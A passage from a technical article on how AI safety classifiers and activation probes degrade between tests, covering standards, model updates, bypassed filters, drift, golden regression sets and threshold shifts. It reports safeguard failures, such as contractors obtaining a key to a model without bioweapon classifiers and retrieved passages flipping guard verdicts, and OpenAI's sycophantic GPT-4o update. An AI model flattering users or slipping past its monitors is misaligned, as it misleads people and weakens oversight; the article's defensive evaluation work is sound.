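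That proviso reflects the other idea that carries over, the distinction between changes a test can reveal and those it cannot. Suppose a developer tests a classifier only on English text and its miss rate rises for requests in Swahili. Running the test every hour instead of every month would not reveal the rise any sooner.

This split is much harder to quantify for a classifier than for a valve. Safety classifiers have no public failure database to supply weights, and there appears to be no established method for calculating their proof-test coverage. The weights would also have to reflect how much each kind of change raises the miss rate, because a frequent small rise may matter less than a rare large one. Even then, an attacker could make any set of weights out of date. Coverage is still useful for considering what a test would miss, but a figure such as 80% for a classifier test would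 be a judgement.

The assumption of a constant failure rate λ does not hold for a learned classifier, and without it the formulas cannot predict the classifier's average miss rate. A miss rate also does not establish a safety integrity level (SIL). A miss rate of 5% falls within the SIL 1 band, but that band is for functions with few demands, and the 5% holds only for one distribution of inputs. A SIL claim also requires the developer to meet the rest of the standard, including its rules for software development.

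### What the standards require

Standards bodies are still working out how to treat learned components. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and that a trained model is usually a black box. Statistical techniques could in theory cover such software, but he calls their use for safety-related software controversial.

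TR 5469 came out in January 2024, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is still listed as current. It offers guidance and contains no mandatory requirements, though Ladkin notes that courts may treat even a document of this kind as evidence of accepted practice. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards.
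- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. In the report's example scheme, a model that is part of a safety function may learn only during development, which rules out a classifier that keeps learning from live traffic.

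TR 5469 divides changing conditions into data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs in use move away from those in the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right output changes. For a safety classifier, new slang would cause data drift, and a new policy on what counts as harmful would cause concept drift. The report recommends looking for sources of data drift during the risk analysis and, ideally, building drift detection into the system. It also warns that model updates create their own safety problems, such as how to recognise a failed update. Its guidance on drift gives no test interval or method for calculating coverage.

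Mandatory requirements should come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, a three-part technical specification. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. According to DIN, its German counterpart, Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside the functional safety standards, Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. ISO and IEC registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, so that part at least was still some way from publication.

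The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. According to its project record, IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval in June 2026, and voting on both the general part and the software part is due to close on 13 November. Under the 2025 draft, the standard would apply to Class I software, and to Class II software only together with TS 22440. If the standard appears first, developers of Class II systems will have to wait for TS 22440. For Class III, the draft allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software.

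The new edition also revises the annex on software "proven in use", according to IEC. Ladkin and Littlewood had criticised the existing annex as sparse and sometimes misleading. The standard still largely excludes deliberate attacks. Engineers must consider such attacks in the hazard and risk analysis, but IEC refers engineers to separate security standards for anything further.

IEC's list of changes to the software part includes new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. Of the announced changes, this is the closest to periodic re-verification. But a regression test follows a change made by the developer, so a new jailbreak or a shift in users' language would not trigger one. A proof test takes place on a schedule, whether or not anyone knows of a change.

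Most companies that run chatbot classifiers probably do not have to follow these standards. IEC 61508 covers systems that protect people, property and the environment from hazards in physical equipment, such as machinery and process plants, and a filter on a chatbot's replies does not normally control such equipment.

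## What makes a deployed safety classifier worse between tests?

A safety classifier's miss rate can rise without anyone retraining it, because of an update to the language model it monitors, a fault in the software that feeds it, a shift in what users write, a new evasion method, or a change in the policy it is supposed to enforce. To know what a test of the classifier would miss, a developer needs a list of failure modes like the one engineers use for a valve, but there appears to be no standard list for safety classifiers.

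### Classifiers that depend on another model

A frozen classifier gives the same input the same score, but the input is not always text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states of a language model. As the model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word or piece of a word. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

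score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

The a's are the activations, and the developer sets the weights w and the constant b by training on labelled examples. A probe adds very little computation because the language model already computes the activations, whereas a separate text classifier has to process the whole conversation itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a "production-grade system" that combines linear probes with external classifiers and needs a fortieth of the baseline classifier's computation.

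The probe's weights suit only one version of the language model. Suppose a model has just two activations. Harmful prompts produce (2, 0), harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and the probe's weights are 1 and 0, so harmful prompts score 2 and harmless ones score 0. After an update, harmful prompts produce (0, 2), while harmless ones still produce (0, 0). The activations still separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but the probe now scores both 0.

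A classifier that reads text does not have this weakness, because it gives the same text the same score whichever model is running. Updating the model can still make a text classifier that checks replies less accurate if the new model writes in a style that was rare in the classifier's training data.

### How often updates damage a probe

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes fail in this way. Duan trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes, updated the models and scored the same test prompts again. The study covered four kinds of probe, which Duan calls monitors, and twelve updates. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, which trains the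 model further on new examples.

Duan placed probes at six layers and trained each one five times on different subsamples of the data. The design had 2,880 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample, and Duan completed 2,520. The rest needed quantised versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

Duan measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random item it should flag above a random item it should not. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as one of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC ended below 0.70. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would not show a shift in scores that made the old threshold wrong.

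All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the original weights. In QLoRA, the adapter is added to a quantised model.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
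| Quantisation, weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, activation-aware method | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every form of fine-tuning, whichever cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07 was used to define a large drop. Duan's explanation is that quantisation is designed to preserve what the model does, so it tends to leave the model's internal states nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

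Duan also concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the QLoRA condition used only an adapter for safety training, whereas the LoRA figures average over three adapters with different purposes. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from the safety training.

What the probe was looking for mattered almost as much as the update.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before the update | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
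|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (personal information in the prompt) | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness (harmful prompts) | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes (synthetic prompts about serious situations) | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal (unsafe prompts against safe ones that resemble them) | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells they cover are for quantisation, which produced only 16 of the 768 large drops. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused a large drop in more than 80% of its privacy cells and at least half of its harmfulness cells, but in no more than 12% of its refusal cells.

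A fall in AUROC can matter even if it isn't large. Across all updates, the harmfulness monitor's median AUROC loss was only 0.024, but its miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by a median of 10 percentage points.

### Moved, not erased

To check whether fine-tuning had removed the information that the probes relied on, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost performance. The updated models still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but in a different combination of activations, as in the two-number example.

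Duan then tried to repair the old probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, finds a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if the probe recovered half of its loss or ended above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. For the privacy probes, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Deliberately scrambled mappings made the scores worse, so the gains did not come from applying just any mapping.

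The repair takes little work, but someone first has to know that the probe needs it. A stale probe still produces scores, and nothing in them shows that they have lost their meaning. Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. It ranked the cells better than simple tables of past averages when the type of update was not in its training data, but the advantage was small when the language model was not in that data. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to check first, not to replace the check.

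The study covers only linear probes on two models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Its 2,520 cells are not independent, because the separate and merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same cells and the five subsamples came from one dataset. Duan's confidence interval of 40% to 47% for large drops after LoRA treats the cells as independent, so it is probably too narrow. The experiment is good evidence that quantisation and fine-tuning differ in their effects, but weak evidence for the rate of large drops that another developer should expect.

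*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a later preprint, also finds that fine-tuning harms frozen probes much more than quantisation does. But it reports clear deterioration after refusal training on XSTest, whereas Duan's refusal monitor, which used the same set of prompts, seldom had a large drop. Different models or training data could explain the disagreement. Until this is resolved, a developer should not assume that refusal probes are safe from updates.

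### Faults between the user and the classifier

A classifier can also fail because the item never reaches it. Anthropic disclosed an example in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

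The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of harmful requests. The gap had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no sudden fall in blocked requests for anyone to notice. The proof-test formulas assume that a device works at the start of its first interval, but this one was more like a shutdown valve that had never been connected to its sensor. A test that sent items straight to the classifier would presumably have passed throughout the eleven months. A tester would have had to send an item by the contractors' own route to reveal the gap.

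Anthropic afterwards had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from testers deliberately attacking the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends partly on how often the model missed misuse, since staff read only conversations it had flagged.

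Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the risk as very low while the gap was still open, and did not cover the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised the rating to low, and The Next Web quotes the company as saying there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In a shorter failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the failure within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, so nearly all of the two weeks passed before Anthropic knew.

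Filters elsewhere in a company can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary (thezvi, 2026), quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured and had not removed them "for several model generations without anyone noticing". These were not safety classifiers on live traffic, but the example shows how long a filter can go on failing when people assume it works.

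Large services have many places where such a gap could open. Anthropic gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict. Any such exemption needs a switch, which somebody can set wrongly. The same model may also have different filters on different platforms, so a test on one platform cannot show that the filters on another are working. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse images that Google runs on requests to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's own filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections.

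Other faults leave the classifier running, but in an outdated version or on incomplete input. An engineer might restore an old version during an outage and forget to switch back. A software change might send the classifier only the first half of a long document while the language model receives all of it. These examples are hypothetical, but either fault could raise the miss rate without producing an error message.

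A developer who rents a classifier from a supplier may not control which version is running. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, cites a 2023 finding that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models that researchers were using it to compare.

Companies rarely disclose publicly that a safeguard was inactive. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account. Nobody outside the companies can therefore estimate how often classifiers are bypassed, and Anthropic's openness is not evidence that it has more such gaps than its competitors.

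### Changes in what people write

Developers often watch for changes in users' language or interests by comparing recent inputs with older ones and raising an alarm if the overall difference is large. This can miss changes in harmful items, which are usually a small part of the traffic. If they make up 1% of requests, even a complete change in their content alters only 1% of the recent inputs.

*DriftGuard* (2026) applied a toxicity classifier to later data from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. The overall difference from the earlier data stayed below the alarm level, but the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the study's measure of the risk of missing toxic comments rose by 0.0123. Separate monitors for identity attacks did raise an alarm.

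The effect of this seemingly small rise in missed comments depends on volume. If the miss rate rose by 1.23 percentage points in the invented service described earlier, which receives 2,400 harmful requests a day, the classifier would miss about 30 more of them every day. It is uncertain how far the result applies to chatbot classifiers, since people write differently to a chatbot than under a news article.

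A newly shared evasion method can raise the miss rate much faster than ordinary changes in language.

### When the policy changes but the labels do not

A classifier reflects the policy its annotators followed when they labelled the training examples. Companies revise those policies. Anthropic states in its *voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates both its usage policy and its classifiers in response to how people use its models. If the policy changes first, the classifier keeps enforcing the old one.

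Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set contains 1,000 harmful items and the classifier misses 100 of them, or 10%. The set also contains 50 requests for help getting around age checks, which the policy allows and the classifier does not flag. If the company then prohibits such requests, the classifier misses 150 of 1,050 harmful items, or 14.3%. The test will still give a miss rate of 10% until somebody relabels the 50 requests, because its labels, like the classifier, follow the old policy.

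Some newer classifiers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, described in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, take the written policy as part of their input. A developer can change what such a model flags by editing the policy, without retraining. But a test that still uses the old labels would then count correct decisions under the new policy as false positives. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, so developers have a reason to keep using them.

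Retraining a classifier on the new policy can make it miss violations in other areas that it used to catch. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* cites a warning about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in moderation models.

### How each failure could come to light

Most of these failures begin on a particular date, and the developer often has a record of the change that caused them. The developer can use that record to decide when to check the classifier, but can't tell from it whether the classifier got worse.

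| Failure mode | Sudden or gradual | What would announce it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the language model under a probe | Sudden | The release record gives the date; only a retest of the probe shows the damage |
| Wrong version of the classifier | Sudden | A version number in the logs, or changed scores on fixed test items |
| Supplier changes a rented classifier | Sudden | A notice from the supplier, or changed scores on fixed test items |
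| Truncated input | Sudden | A mismatch between the length of the text sent and the text scored |
| Classifier bypassed on one route | Sudden, or present from the start | A known harmful item sent by that route, or fewer classifier calls than requests |
| Change in users' language or interests | Usually gradual | Newly labelled samples of recent traffic; an overall drift alarm may stay silent |
| New evasion method | Sudden at first, then spreading | Deliberate attacks by testers, outside tips, or reports of harm |
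| Policy changes, labels do not | Sudden | The date of the policy revision; the old test gives no sign |

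## How much degradation can a golden regression set reveal?

A golden set is a fixed collection of labelled items that a developer runs through a classifier, at every new version or test interval, to check that the classifier has not got worse. It is a classifier's closest equivalent to a proof test. A golden set can miss a failure because it contains no examples of it, or too few for the failure to stand out. Adding more items of the kinds already in the set fixes only the second problem.

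### Building and running the set

In 2023, OpenAI described a golden set for content moderation as a small number of examples that policy experts choose and label according to the written policy. A language model then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. VentureBeat suggested that such a set could include obvious violations, ambiguous cases and content that clearly complies. A regression set needs all three. Borderline items are usually the first to be classified differently when a classifier's scores shift, and harmless items make it possible to measure the false-positive rate.

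Even a few labelling errors can substantially distort the measured miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 50 items in a hypothetical set of 1,000 labelled harmful. If those 50 include 20 harmless items that were mislabelled, 40% of the apparent misses are correct decisions. Having two people label each item independently catches many of these errors.

The developer then freezes the set by giving it a version number, recording which policy the labels follow, and requiring a new version for any edit. Otherwise, a change in the result could come from the set instead of the classifier. Each run should store the score and decision for every item as well as the totals.

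A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version of a classifier unless it meets set criteria. For example, a gate might require a miss rate of at most 5%, a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and no new misses in the most serious categories. Choosing the gate's measure is a separate problem, because some common measures don't depend on the classifier's decision threshold.

### When the set has no example of the failure

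On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets, "generally looked good" before the release. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it.

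None of OpenAI's release evaluations for the chat model specifically measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its research on related problems had not become part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, later called this the wrong decision, and began a full rollback on 28 April. Ten times as many maths and coding questions would not have revealed the sycophancy. A classifier's test set likewise cannot reveal degradation in behaviour that it does not measure.

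A set can also cover the right topics in the wrong form. Many AI products search for relevant documents and add them to the user's query, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these added documents change a safety classifier's verdict. The study used three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers), and two general OpenAI models prompted to do the same job.

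One study ran each classifier twice on 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks, once with the query alone and once with five Wikipedia passages added. Adding the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of queries on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across classifiers. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of queries, and 90% of its changes were from right to wrong, so the passages must have raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points. A single passage was enough to cause many of the changes.

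About 14% of verdicts on harmless queries flipped, but most of these changes were corrections. She and her colleagues suggest that encyclopedia text pushes the classifiers towards a verdict of "safe", which reduces false positives and increases misses. When the classifiers judged replies instead of queries, an average of 8.4% of verdicts flipped.

If a product sends the classifier documents along with the query, a golden set of bare queries would not reveal the problem, however many queries it had. A developer can easily check for it by running each item with and without documents and counting how often the classification changes. Counting the changes requires no labels, but labels are necessary to tell a correction from a new error.

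### When the set has too few examples

If a classifier misses none of 300 harmful items, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to the population from which the developer randomly drew the items, so a set that experts picked by hand gives no such bound for live traffic. For a category with only ten items, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 26%, even if the classifier misses none of them.

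Most classifiers miss some items, so the developer usually needs to know whether the miss rate has risen. Let p₀ be the old miss rate and p₁ the higher one that the test should detect. A standard approximation for the number of harmful items needed is:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its power). For a rise from 5% to 10%, the bracket is about 12.2, and its square is about 150.

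| Rise in miss rate | Harmful items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 20 |
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 10% to 15% | 250 |
| 5% to 7% | 820 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic for small sets. With 150 items, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% raises the expected number of misses from 7.5 to 15. An alarm set at 13 or more misses would go off about 4% of the time if the miss rate had not changed, and about 75% of the time if it had risen to 10%. The formula also treats the old miss rate as known exactly. If the old rate is estimated from an earlier random sample, each of the two samples needs about 340 items.

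The items must be independent too. Developers often enlarge a set by rewording the same prompts, but a classifier that misses one version will probably miss others. If each family has m items and the correlation between their results is ρ, then:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 15 prompts in ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same prompt, the 150 items provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 30%, but far too few to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

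Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes degradation that was hard to detect partly because some of its effects were small. Three infrastructure bugs made replies from Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

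The other two bugs affected how the models chose each next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The other sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. With this bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a test that ran each prompt once could easily miss it.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and deployed changes to small groups first. It says these evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Like OpenAI's account, this concerns models, not classifiers.

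The first bug would have been very hard to detect at the start. If a test had a normal error rate of 5% and every misrouted request failed, the error rate would have risen by less than 0.8 points, which takes about 5,300 items to detect. At the worst hour, about 20 items could have been enough, but only if they went through the live servers and every misrouted one failed. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. A test that sent all its items in one conversation would therefore have counted as far fewer independent items.

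### What the total hides

If a classifier fails completely on a category that makes up 1% of a set, that failure raises the overall miss rate by at most one percentage point. Suppose a set has 1,000 harmful items, ten of them about one rare subject, and the old version misses 50 items but none of those ten. If the new version misses all ten and nothing else changes, the miss rate rises from 5% to 6%. A gate that allows a one-point rise would pass this version.

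Comparing the two runs item by item would reveal ten new misses, all on the same subject. The comparison is this sensitive because both runs use the same items, so differences in difficulty between samples cannot cause a change. If a fault makes a classifier miss an extra 5% of harmful items, a random set of 60 harmful items has a 95% chance of containing at least one new miss. When nobody has retrained the classifier or changed its threshold, even one new miss deserves investigation, because the expected number is zero.

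Retraining makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some decisions will change in both directions even if the new version is just as good. McNemar's test, which Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used to compare guard models, deals with such paired results. If b items were right only in the old version and c only in the new one, the test statistic is:

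χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With ten new misses and no corrections, the statistic is 10, which chance alone would produce about 0.2% of the time. But if the new version also catches ten harmful items on other subjects that the old one missed, the miss rate stays at 5% and the statistic is zero. The developer would have to look at which items changed to see that an entire category had failed.

Real guard models have changed in a similar way. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 items written to follow or break rules from over 150 policy documents. The table compares two versions of Llama Guard on some groups of these items, with the paper's detection rates converted to miss rates.

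| Items based on | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 61% | 96% |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 76% | 97% |
| Code generation rules | 93% | 71% |
| Finance rules | 51% | 39% |
| Equal-weight average of all 12 groups | 63% | 60% |

The average improved slightly even though detection of violations under the two EU laws almost disappeared. The items follow the published rules rather than Meta's own safety policy, so some of the misses may be content Llama Guard was never meant to flag, but the average still doesn't show the drop. A company that relied on the older version for data protection would have wanted to see the GDPR result before upgrading.

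Overall accuracy can also hide whether a classifier flags too much harmless content or misses too much harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven benchmarks into one test of ten moderation models. One model flagged 85% of the harmless content, while another missed 54% of the harmful content. Hu published the fixed list of items and the decisions for each one, which is the kind of record a developer needs to compare versions.

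### How a golden set loses coverage

A golden set that revealed most failures when it was new will reveal fewer as it ages. One reason is leakage, in which test items enter the training data. If a developer retrains a classifier on missed items that are also in the golden set, the new version may pass because it has memorised them, while still missing similar requests. The developer can avoid this by training on the original items and putting newly written variants in the golden set.

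Test items can overstate a classifier's performance even if none of them appears in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to train and test probes that detect malicious prompts. Under ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the prompts and tests on the rest, the probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For the four language models in the main comparison, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

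The drop probably occurs because the datasets have recognisable styles. Six of them contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the source of a prompt. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. Removing 14 of the features identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole drop.

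The drop also varied widely between datasets. On one, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%, although each dataset's two figures come from different samples. A golden set from the same sources as the training data therefore overstates how well a classifier handles unfamiliar requests. Its items may also keep passing while the classifier gets worse on everything else.

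Young reports a larger gap for existing guard models from other organisations. Ten models classified 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young wrote for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The mix of prompts explains part of the gap for some models. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a model that allows nearly everything would score much worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3 (8B) fell by 26 points overall but by only about three on harmful prompts, assuming it allowed the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard's detection of harmful prompts fell by more than 50 points, which the mix of prompts can't explain.

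Even that fall doesn't prove that Alibaba had trained the model on the public prompts, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts were also harder, because they disguised their purpose as business or research. Some labels are debatable too. In one example, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access the supplier database, which a classifier might reasonably allow. The study is good evidence that a public benchmark can be a poor guide to performance on new prompts, but weaker evidence of leakage.

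Developers can also overfit to a private set just by using its results to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 150 harmful items. If their errors were independent, the best version would typically show a miss rate between 5% and 6% by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. Trying versions until one passes is similar to the offshore operators' habit of repeating a valve test until the valve closed.

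In a small example from *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of an attack detector on the same 50 items, then combined three networks, one of them chosen partly because it detected every jailbreak in that set. The combined detector had an F1 score of 0.92 on the 50 items (F1 balances misses against false positives, and a perfect score is 1). On 200 unseen items, its AUROC was a modest 0.747. The two measures are not directly comparable, and the researchers say the small set was for exploring ideas and may overlap with public attacks. However, one early version had F1 scores on both sets, 0.87 on the 50 items and 0.67 on the 200 unseen ones.

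A developer can limit this by keeping a second, sealed set for final release decisions and replacing it once it has influenced many of them. The developer also needs to add new items because policies and attacks change. Results on the new items should be reported separately from those on the frozen items, because a combined total can't be compared over time.

### Measuring coverage

A developer can measure part of a golden set's coverage by planting known faults and counting how many the set catches. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they introduce small errors into a program to see whether its tests fail. No published study appears to examine this method for safety classifiers. The closest step in the two companies' accounts is Anthropic's development of evaluations that can "more reliably differentiate between working and broken implementations".

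The procedure would start with the list of ways a classifier can fail. The developer would make test copies of the whole system, put one fault in each, run the golden set, and record whether the release gate blocks the copy. Varying the severity and details of each fault would give a detection rate, which would replace the engineer's judgement in the valve calculation. The numbers below are illustrative.

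| Planted fault | Weight | Copies caught | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of the classifier restored | 20% | 10 of 10 | 20% |
| Probe left unchanged after the language model was fine-tuned | 25% | 9 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Second half of long inputs cut off | 20% | 2 of 10 | 4% |
| More misses in a language missing from the set | 15% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Classifier bypassed on one route | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
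| Total | 100% | | 46.5% |

The rows with low detection rates are more useful than the total because they show what to fix. The set needs longer items and another language, and the tester needs to send some items by every route that users take. The weights are still guesses, and a developer who plants only gross faults will overestimate the coverage. Ten copies are also few, since catching all ten is compatible with missing up to 26% of such faults.

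People can also plant only the faults they have thought of. In HSE's valve example, more than a third of dangerous failures had unknown causes. If a third of a classifier's failures were of kinds missing from the list, and the golden set caught none of them, the coverage in the example would be 31%.

In escape analysis, the developer takes each real failure that the tests missed and asks whether any item in the set could have revealed it. If none could, the set needs new items. This was OpenAI's case, and the company afterwards began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. If a suitable item existed but the tester ran it on a system without the fault, the test needs to run where the fault occurs. Anthropic responded to its routing bug by planning to run evaluations continuously on its live systems, and to the stray characters by adding a test for them. If an item failed but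 the total score still passed, the developer should change the gate rather than the set.

Over time, these records also give a rough estimate of coverage. If the golden set has caught 12 failures and missed 8 that were found later, it has caught 60% of the known failures. The true share is probably lower because the count leaves out undiscovered failures, just as a company's records may leave out valve leaks if it never tests for them.

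## Can a classifier pass its test while its threshold has gone wrong?

A classifier can pass its test even though its threshold has gone wrong if the test measures AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The classifier's decisions depend on whether each score is above or below a fixed threshold. If every score moves by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but enough items can cross the threshold to change the operating point a great deal.

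### An example with invented scores

Suppose that harmless items have normally distributed scores with mean 0, harmful items have normally distributed scores with mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold T at 2.33, which about 1% of harmless items exceed. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then:

AUROC = Φ((harmful mean − harmless mean)/√2)

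false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(T − harmless mean)

miss rate = Φ(T − harmful mean)

AUROC uses only the difference between the two means, so a shift that affects both cancels out. The error rates have no such protection.

| Change in scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 5% |
| All scores fall by 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.1% | 17% |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 0.998 | 15% | 0.1% |
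| Only harmful scores fall by 0.7 | 0.990 | 1% | 17% |

In the invented service with 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful requests an hour, the fall of 0.7 would raise misses from about 5 an hour to 17. It would also cut false positives from about 98 an hour to 12, so users would complain less and the team might think the classifier had improved. The classifier would have failed open, letting through more requests than the developer intended. With the rise of 1.3, it would fail closed and block about 1,500 harmless requests an hour, which somebody would soon report.

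The last row shows a different kind of fault, because the classifier has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones. AUROC falls, but by less than 0.01. In this example, AUROC would not drop by 0.05 until the classifier was missing about half of all harmful items.

### What happened after real updates

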